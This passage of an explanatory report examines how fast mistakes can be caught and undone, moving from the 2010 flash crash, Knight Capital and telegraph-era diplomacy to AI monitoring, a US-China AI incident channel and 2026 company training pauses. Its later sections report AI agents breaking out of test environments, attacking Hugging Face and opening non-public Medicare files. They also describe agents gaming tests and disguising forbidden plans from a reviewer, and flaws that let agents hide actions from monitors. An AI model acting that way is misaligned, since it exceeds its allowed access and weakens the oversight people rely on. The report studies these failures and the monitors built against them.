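| 2:00 p.m. | The Dow Jones index is down about 1.5% for the day |
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| About 2:41 | High-frequency traders, who have been buying, start to sell |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-Mini price stabilizes |
| From about 2:45 | Buyers disappear for many individual shares, and some trade for a penny or for $100,000 |
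| 2:51 | The program stops selling |
| After the close | Exchanges cancel more than 20,000 trades |

Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* reports that share indexes fell by more than 5% in five minutes and recovered nearly all of the loss in the next 90 seconds.

CME's computers imposed the five-second pause automatically. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Misunderstood Finance (2010) quotes the regulators' conclusion that a pause gives people time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset. Few people can reconsider a trade in five seconds, so the pause probably worked mainly by letting other programs and waiting buyers catch up. We can't know what would have happened without the pause, but the recovery began just as trading resumed, while the program was still selling, which is fairly good evidence that the pause helped.

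### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Two years later, no exchange stopped the trading firm Knight Capital in time. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began when a technician forgot to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server still contained a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program split a customer's order into smaller ones, but because of a change in 2005, it could no longer detect when the customer's order had been filled.

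Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 on August 1, 2012, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old program. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. When trading began, the faulty server started sending orders and didn't stop. While the system was still running, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working servers, but this activated the old program on those servers too.

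Knight took 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, it had made four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Knight had almost an hour and a half of warning before the first faulty trade. This correction window was long enough, but the company didn't use it to detect the problem.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. By the end, it had taken positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. At its average pace, it would have passed $2 million in about one second. An automatic stop at $2 million might also have interrupted normal business, but a limit 100 times as high would still have stopped the system within about a minute and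 a half.

### What a trading halt requires

An exchange can halt trading within seconds because it has decided beforehand when to do so. Its rules specify what to measure, what value triggers a halt and what happens next, and traders accept those rules when they join. Nobody has to find out why prices are falling before the halt begins.

Price bands are similar but prevent individual trades. After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced bands around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the average is $40, nobody can trade the share below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

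Choosing which measure should trigger a halt is difficult even in a market where everything has a price. The 2010 flash crash triggered none of the market-wide halts, according to Benzinga's *SEC Report*. Knight's faulty trades helped to move prices by more than 5% in only 75 of the 154 stocks, so price bands would have missed much of the problem, while a limit on the firm's total position would have caught it.

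A halt also has to cover every place where people can trade. CME could pause the E-Mini because that contract traded on CME's own system. But shares traded on many exchanges, which had different rules for slowing trading. After the crash, CME called for the same price limits across all linked markets. Regulators could coordinate the exchanges because they already supervised all of them.

### Procurement, contracts and hiring

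Suppose a retailer's AI purchasing agents sign 300 supply contracts over a weekend, all based on a false safety certificate. The contracts don't go through an exchange, so nobody can halt the whole market. There is also no single number to monitor, because the prices may look normal and each contract may have different terms.

The retailer can still stop its own agents. The controls Knight lacked would also suit such a company, which could limit how much its agents may commit per day, or how many contracts they may sign before a person checks a sample. The limits need to cover all of its agents together, because 50 agents that can each spend $10,000 without approval can spend $500,000 between them.

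Payment companies could provide something closer to a market-wide halt. PayPal explains that under an earlier version of AP2, the customer's bank learns from the payment record that an agent is involved and whether a person was present. A bank could use this information to hold back suspicious agent payments while letting ordinary ones through. But AP2 doesn't define such a halt, and a payment company can't stop two firms from signing a contract with payment due in three months.

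Ordinary purchases are often easy to cancel. Payment may take seconds, but if delivery takes several days, the buyer has that time to notice a mistake, and EU consumers can usually return online purchases within 14 days of delivery. EU law also requires a delay for large public contracts. However fast the negotiation, public bodies must normally wait at least ten days between announcing the winner and signing the contract, so that losing bidders can object.

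Business contracts become harder to undo as other people rely on them. Suppose each contract leads agents to sign two more that depend on it, and each round takes a day. After five days, 62 other contracts depend on the first. If people negotiated the same deals and needed a week for each round, no other contracts would depend on the first yet, and the company could still cancel it without affecting anyone else. The exchanges in 2010 could undo trades more easily because they canceled the worst ones on the same day, before the shares and money had changed hands.

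An employer can withdraw a mistaken job offer, but it can't give the candidate back the job they quit to accept it. Mistaken rejections are even harder to correct. If an employer's agent turns down 2,000 applicants by mistake, there is no contract to cancel, and most of the applicants will never learn of the error. By the time anyone finds it, someone else may have the job.

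## How the telegraph and hotlines changed crisis decisions

Governments had to deal with faster messages long before AI agents existed. Until the 1860s, a government in a dispute with one overseas waited weeks for a reply. The telegraph cut the wait to hours, but ministers still needed as long as before to read, argue and decide. *Under the Wire* (Nickles, 2003) describes the change through the War of 1812, the Trent affair of 1861 and the Zimmermann telegram of 1917. The table compares the Trent affair with three later crises.

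| Crisis | Time for a message to arrive | Time allowed for an answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trent affair, 1861 | 12 to 19 days by ship | 7 days | The United States gave way |
| Ems telegram, 1870 | Hours | No formal deadline, but France decided within two days | War |
| July 1914 | Hours | 48 hours for Serbia, 12 for Russia | World war |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Up to about 12 hours | About a day, at the end | The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles |

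Four cases can't show that fast messages cause wars. Governments with telegraphs also settled many crises peacefully, including the British-French confrontation at Fashoda in 1898 and two disputes over Morocco before 1914. But the four cases help distinguish how long a message takes to arrive from how long people have to think about it.

### When messages crossed the Atlantic by ship

On November 8, 1861, during the American Civil War, US Navy captain Charles Wilkes stopped the British mail ship *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys on their way to Europe. The news didn't reach London until November 27, because the first Atlantic cable had failed in 1858 after a few weeks. The British cabinet drafted a demand for the envoys' release and an apology. Prince Albert, Queen Victoria's husband, softened it so that the United States could say Wilkes had acted without orders.

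The demand reached the British minister in Washington, Lord Lyons, on December 18. He was instructed to allow seven days for an answer and then leave. Lyons informally told the US secretary of state, William Seward, what was coming, and didn't start the seven days until December 23. President Lincoln's cabinet argued about the demand on Christmas Day and agreed the next day to release the envoys.

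The delays gave both sides time to calm down, and many people have since argued that a working cable would have led to war. But a cable might instead have ended the dispute sooner. On November 30, Seward wrote to the American minister in London that Wilkes had acted without instructions, which was the assurance the British needed. His letter took more than two weeks to arrive, while Britain was sending thousands of troops to Canada.

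Lyons could add four days because nobody in London could tell him not to. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Under the Wire*, Nickles found that the telegraph didn't always end this kind of freedom, though people often assume it let governments instruct their diplomats at every step.

The War of 1812 shows the harm slow messages could do. Britain announced on June 16, 1812, that it would suspend the trade restrictions that were one of the main American grievances. Congress declared war two days later without knowing this. Negotiators signed a peace treaty in Ghent on December 24, 1814, but the news had not reached New Orleans when British troops attacked on January 8. About 2,000 of them were killed, wounded or captured.

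The treaty required the fighting to stop only once both governments had ratified it, so news of the signature alone wouldn't have obliged either army to stop. But the US Senate approved the treaty the day after receiving it in February, so with a telegraph both governments could probably have ratified it before the battle. It is less clear that a telegraph would have prevented the war, because the two countries also disagreed about Britain's practice of forcing sailors from American ships into its navy.

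### The Ems telegram and July 1914

In 1870, the telegraph helped Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, provoke a war. On July 13, the French ambassador approached the Prussian king in the spa town of Ems and asked him to promise that no prince of his family would ever again seek the Spanish throne. The king refused, and an official telegraphed an account to Berlin. Bismarck shortened it so that the exchange sounded insulting to both countries and released it to the press that evening. France declared war six days later.

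The French government's own ambassador had telegraphed that the king was courteous, but when members of parliament asked to see the dispatches, the majority voted against the request. A slower telegraph would have made Bismarck's trick harder, but French leaders had enough information to check his version and chose not to do so before acting on it.

In July 1914, some of the delay came from governments rather than the telegraph. After the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Austria-Hungary took almost four weeks to prepare its ultimatum to Serbia, then allowed 48 hours for an answer. Serbia accepted most of the demands on July 25, but the German emperor, Wilhelm II, didn't read its reply until the morning of July 28. He wrote that it removed every reason for war. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia by telegram the same day.

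The next evening, the telegraph did help correct a decision, but only briefly. Tsar Nicholas II had agreed to mobilize the whole Russian army, but he canceled the order after receiving a telegram from Wilhelm. His generals and foreign minister persuaded him to reinstate it on July 30, partly because a limited mobilization would have disrupted preparations for a full one. Germany's war plan relied on defeating France before Russia was ready, so every day of Russian mobilization made waiting more dangerous for Germany. On July 31, Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilizing.

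In terms of the correction window, the telegraph made it quicker to learn of a problem and send a remedy (D and E), but the mobilization schedules shortened the time before the damage became irreversible (H). Even Wilhelm struggled to change the schedules. After a telegram on August 1 seemed to promise French neutrality, he wanted to send the whole army east. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men, though a German railway general later insisted that the army could have changed direction. The promise of neutrality turned out to be a misunderstanding.

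Historians disagree about how much telegrams and short deadlines contributed to the outbreak of war in 1914. Stephen Kern argued in *The Culture of Time and Space* that they overwhelmed diplomats who were used to a slower pace. Fritz Fischer put much more weight on the aims of German leaders, who he argued were willing to risk a major war. If Fischer is right, more time might have changed little. Austria-Hungary could have given Serbia two weeks to answer its ultimatum, but chose two days partly because it wanted a war with Serbia.

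### Thirteen days over Cuba

On October 16, 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Recordings of that day's meetings show that he and most of his advisers leaned toward bombing the missiles. The Soviets didn't know he had found out, so his advisers could argue in secret for almost a week. By the time he spoke to the public on October 22, he had chosen a naval blockade, which left room for the Soviets to back down.

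The president's brother Robert Kennedy, who took part in the meetings, later wrote that a decision made in 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". He was defending a policy he had helped to make, but the recordings support him. An attack would also have been more dangerous than the advisers realized, because Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that US intelligence didn't know about.

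*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert Kennedy's judgment and calculates that if the crisis had moved ten times faster, its thirteen days would have lasted 31 hours. The president would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

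Slow messages, however, contributed little to the careful thinking. The Americans could debate for the first six days because they kept their discovery secret and the missiles weren't all ready to fire. Once the two leaders began to bargain, delay became dangerous. Khrushchev's long letter of October 26, which offered a way out, took almost 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with tougher terms before Kennedy had answered the first. The Soviet ambassador later recalled that a Western Union messenger collected his coded telegrams by bicycle. On October 28, Khrushchev had his agreement to withdraw the missiles broadcast by radio because the usual route was too slow.

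Arkhipov's captain had no contact with Moscow and thought war might already have begun. Learning that it had not would have helped him more than an extra day to think.

### Why the hotline used text

On June 20, 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in Geneva to set up a direct line, which opened on August 30. The line carried typed messages between teleprinters, although it is popularly pictured as a red telephone. The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each government wrote in its own language, encrypted its messages, and promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. Operators tested the line every hour.

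Text was slower than speech, but in a crisis it let translators work from exact words, let advisers read a message before the leader answered, and gave both sides a record. A leader on the telephone might react in anger or misunderstand an interpreter. The text hotline therefore removed most of the transmission delay while still leaving leaders time to think.

The teleprinters ran at about 66 words a minute, so a 3,000-word letter would have taken 45 minutes instead of almost 12 hours. But a nuclear missile needs only about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries. A leader could use the hotline to prevent a launch, but after one there might not be time to send a long letter, let alone translate and discuss it. The bombers of the 1950s took hours to reach their targets, and their crews could turn back if they received an order in time, but missiles could not be recalled after launch.

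During the Six-Day War of 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged about 20 messages over the hotline. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviets that the US aircraft heading for the area were only going to help the ship. The Soviets might have concluded from radar alone that the United States was entering the war.

A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defense minister, and China refused.

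### A US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a similar channel for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20, in talks that left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The governments announced the agreement, along with a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. Their official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

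The channel could prevent the kind of misunderstanding that Johnson feared in 1967. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche asking how either government would convince the other that AI agents breaking into its infrastructure weren't part of a deliberate attack. Such a break-in could easily happen by accident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

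A government can't warn another about an incident it hasn't heard of. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed by VOA, says the United States and China would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to July 11–13, but the company didn't learn until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the target had been Chinese, even an instant hotline could not have carried OpenAI's explanation before July 20.

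Triolo also thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful warning might have to describe how an agent got past a security system, and the other side could copy the method. Governments also risked exposing secrets when they used the telegraph. In 1917, British codebreakers intercepted a telegram in which Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance. Its publication helped bring the United States into the First World War.

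The 1963 agreement specified the equipment, the route and the languages, while the September 2026 announcement covers the new channel in a single sentence. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, listed what negotiators still had to settle: which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what to do if one side fails to report.

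Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to always involve humans in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

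Such a promise also wouldn't guarantee anyone time to think. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on AI recommendations. An officer with two minutes to approve a strike would still be involved in the decision, but he would have far less time than Kennedy's advisers had.

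China and the United States scheduled their next round of AI talks for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before that date, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such rules could prevent some incidents, whereas the channel can help only after an incident has begun.

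## Automating detection, review and repair

A hotline can carry a warning only after someone has noticed a problem. AI can help people notice problems sooner, choose a remedy and carry it out. If all three steps sped up as much as the actions they are meant to correct, people would still have time to undo a harmful decision. So far, AI has sped up finding errors and writing repairs more than it has sped up the decisions in between.

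### Detecting a harm

AI companies now use AI to monitor their own agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

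For high-risk tests, Anthropic has built a classifier that detects attempts to break out of the test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Detection is almost immediate for attempts the classifier recognizes.

But monitoring only detects failures if someone turns it on. Anthropic had mostly checked samples of its test records after the fact. In April 2026, one of its models gained unauthorized access to a real computer system during a test, and the company missed this for about three months, according to a letter published by Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and reported three incidents on July 30. Finding them took at most a week, so nearly all the delay came before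 the review began.

AI can also find patterns in what the public writes. The UK government says its Consult tool took about two hours and £240 to sort more than 50,000 responses to a water industry review by theme, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. An agency could use similar software to notice that hundreds of benefit recipients are describing the same fault. This wouldn't help people who don't know anything went wrong, such as applicants whom an employer's AI agent rejected by mistake.

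### Deciding on a remedy

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no witnesses. It summarizes each side's claims and uses the documents to draft a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs that decision. The association promotes it as faster and cheaper. A convincing test would compare similar disputes decided with and without the AI, and count how often a second arbitrator would have decided differently.

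AI is better suited to arbitration than to most other disputes because both sides have agreed in advance to accept the result. A government that has made an unlawful decision may be less willing to accept it, as Robodebt showed.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for building AI decision tools before governments urgently need them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want tools for establishing facts, negotiating agreements and advising decision makers to be in wide use by the time AI greatly accelerates research. They don't think governments can wait for a trustworthy superintelligence to advise them. Some dangerous technologies may arrive first, and some tasks, such as reforming slow institutions or agreeing to share power, may be possible only before superintelligence arrives.

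Building AI tools now can be worthwhile even if they will soon be out of date, because most of the work of adopting them would carry over to better models. A ministry can replace a model much faster than it can change its procurement rules, give AI access to its records and learn when to trust the answers. A greater risk than obsolescence is that officials come to rely on a tool before anyone has shown that it improves their decisions.

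### Writing a fix and installing it

Automation has produced its clearest results in software repair. In August 2025, the US military research agency DARPA held the final of a competition in which seven AI systems searched real programs for planted security flaws. Together they found 54 of 70 flaws and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a repair.

Users commonly take weeks or months to install a fix, and some never do. Microsoft had released a fix about two months before the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, but many computers didn't have it yet. Hospitals and factories have to check that an update won't break other equipment, and may have to wait until they can switch a machine off.

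Some repairs are written but not released. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, while testing its own defenses. Brotli's developers had already corrected the underlying mistake in February, but they didn't know it was dangerous, so they hadn't released a new version. The correction reached ordinary users only after OpenAI reported the flaw.

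Suppose developers need 30 days to find and repair a flaw, and users take another 60 to install the repair. If AI cuts the developers' part to one day, users have the repair after 61 days instead of 90. The 60-day wait may also become more dangerous, because attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the published repair. Automatic updates do more to shorten this wait, since users have agreed to them in advance.

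### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI already had AI monitors when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but it wasn't running them on the tests that led to the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent breaking the limits of its test environment |
| July 5 | Security staff open an incident after an outage, then rebuild the affected system |
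| July 8 | The rebuilt system is ready, and cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and the public |

Measured from the start of the attack, the correction came too late. The agents had obtained some private data by July 13, so H was at most about two days. OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents as the source, so W was already about minus seven days before anyone had chosen a remedy. Hugging Face had started its own repairs without knowing who was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some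 login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

OpenAI had about six weeks to prevent the attack after the first visible sign in late May. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know the significance of what another team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or didn't act on. Faster detection wouldn't have helped much unless the people who noticed the problem had also known whom to tell, and that person could have stopped the tests.

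OpenAI has since changed both. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if the alert and the pause had each taken 30 minutes, staff would still have had about 23 hours before the break-in. However, OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this attack, so they may do worse on an incident that looks different.

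### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files in a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI notified the government on September 10, about 12 weeks later, according to the dates in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages the government released to parliament.

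| Period, by Australian dates | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it, by August 12 | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the agency's staff noticed it | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email until the agency confirmed the flaw | 5 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office heard | 9 days |

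OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of training and test runs. It found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Nobody could undo the agent's reading of the other files, so H for that harm was close to zero. But the flaw that let the agent in remained, and until the agency learned about it, someone intending harm could have used it too.

AI could have shortened this delay. Live monitoring might have caught the breach on the day it happened, and software that read the agency's inbox could have saved almost 36 hours. But OpenAI could have saved the 29 days simply by writing to the agency as soon as it recorded the breach. It later conceded it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. It had also sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff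 checked once a day.

### Automated researchers that repair AI models

AI agents can also help repair other AI models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published with Anthropic in August, covers ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to train the behavior out of a small model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then used the score to choose its next attempt.

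The score is the share of the safety gap that a method closes:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behavior. A model that improves from 60% to 90% on a test, for example, closes three-quarters of that gap. The methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

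Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the behaviors. The agents beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, so five of them working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors for training. One researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

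The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in a few cases they tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts.

The main limit is that researchers had already identified each problem behavior and built tests for it, so the agents could always measure their progress. New or very rare failures have no such tests. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the repairs survive extensive further training, and they looked for damage only in math, general knowledge and instruction following.

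In a more realistic trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours. Anthropic's full safety training closed 72% in the released version. This suggests that a company could repair known faults in days, but it doesn't show that the repaired model is safe in other ways.

### Three conditions for a fast correction

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model it was training had begun to game its tests, for example by addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer. The company undid three days of training and changed the tasks that had taught the model to do this. It could act quickly because it could detect the error, its staff already had the authority to stop the training, and it could reverse the action using a saved copy of the model. Trading halts also depend on a measurable signal and authority granted in advance.

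If any of these conditions is missing, speeding up the others may achieve little. OpenAI had detected signs of trouble in May but had no clear rule for acting on them. In the Medicare case, it had no authority to repair the portal and could only tell the agency, so the speed of its repair tools didn't matter. Even a fast response can't make data secret again once someone has copied it.

Institutions can create some of these conditions before they automate a decision. A law could require a benefits agency to suspend automated cuts whenever more than a set share of a random sample of them is wrong. The agency would then check cases continually, and nobody would need to win a lawsuit to stop the cuts. A company that moves its customers' records could keep the originals for an extra six months, so it could reverse mistakes for longer even if it detected them no faster.

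### Objections to automated correction

An AI monitor may overlook the same errors as the AI it checks. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of problems. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of problems get past both. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, more than 5% get past both, and adding more monitors of the same kind barely helps. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, so a company might wrongly conclude that its model is safe. Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 both to do the research and to look for cheating, so their count of 39 could be too low. Companies can reduce the problem by using monitors from different developers, planting known errors and bringing in outside reviewers, but none of these methods reliably finds a type of error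 that nobody has thought of.

False alarms are easier to measure. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 agent tasks a day, ten of which are harmful. If it catches nine of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless tasks, staff receive about 109 alerts, 100 of them false. Checking each one for 30 minutes would take almost 55 hours of staff time a day. People who keep seeing false alarms may also dismiss a real one, and Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed real alerts about faulty training tasks. If a second, more careful monitor removed 95% of the false alarms and kept all the real alerts, staff would have 14 alerts to check, which would take seven hours.

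Criminals can also adapt to a monitor by testing their methods against it, and a model that is penalized whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving may learn to hide the misbehavior instead of stopping. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid teaching models to evade it. It also admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of the severe problems behind its 2026 incidents, and that monitoring gets harder as models advance. Defenders can respond by using AI to attack their own systems first, as OpenAI did in September, when it found flaws it hadn't known about. This keeps defenders from falling behind only if their agents are at least as good as the attackers'.

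Another worry is that nobody will be accountable if software detects a problem, chooses the remedy and applies it. One answer is to let software make only temporary stops and have a named person decide what happens next. This works well for stopping an AI agent, because a mistaken stop wastes only some computing time. But stopping a disability benefit can do lasting harm, as it did to Eldridge's family, so when a case is in doubt, the system should keep paying until a person has reviewed it.

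### Pauses that companies chose

Waiting for an electrical transformer or a court date may give people time to correct a mistake, but nobody planned the delay for that purpose, and often nobody uses the time. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down deliberately.

| Company and period | What stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks | Two weeks |
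| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity tests and the riskier parts of reinforcement learning | Unauthorized actions by its models during tests | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The first and longest stage of training its next model | No incident; the company raised its own safety standard | At least six weeks |

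During its summer pause, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Anthropic used its pause to build the classifier that blocks escape attempts, and by August 31 most of the training had resumed.

OpenAI's improvements weren't enough, because another model got around its limits in September. The company paused again and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found, blocked internet access and resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day suspension, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, described several more vulnerabilities they had found in a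 review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its safeguards in regular use, but they had not verified this.

The latest pause is different because no incident forced it. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). In the meantime, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller experiments continue, so the company will make up some of the lost time. Amodei says he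 will extend the pause if security isn't good enough by January.

OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. As far as the published accounts show, they didn't match the six-week delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

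That closeness also limits how much time one company's pause can give everyone else:

time gained = the shorter of the pause and the lead over the next company

If Anthropic pauses for six weeks and a competitor is three weeks behind, the world gets three extra weeks before someone has the more capable model. If the competitor is already ahead, the pause gains no time, although Anthropic's own model may still be safer. Voluntary measures don't bind companies that prefer to keep going, so Amodei wants Congress to make safety tests and audits compulsory. A US law could hold back every American developer at once, but the time it gained would still depend on how far behind Chinese companies were.
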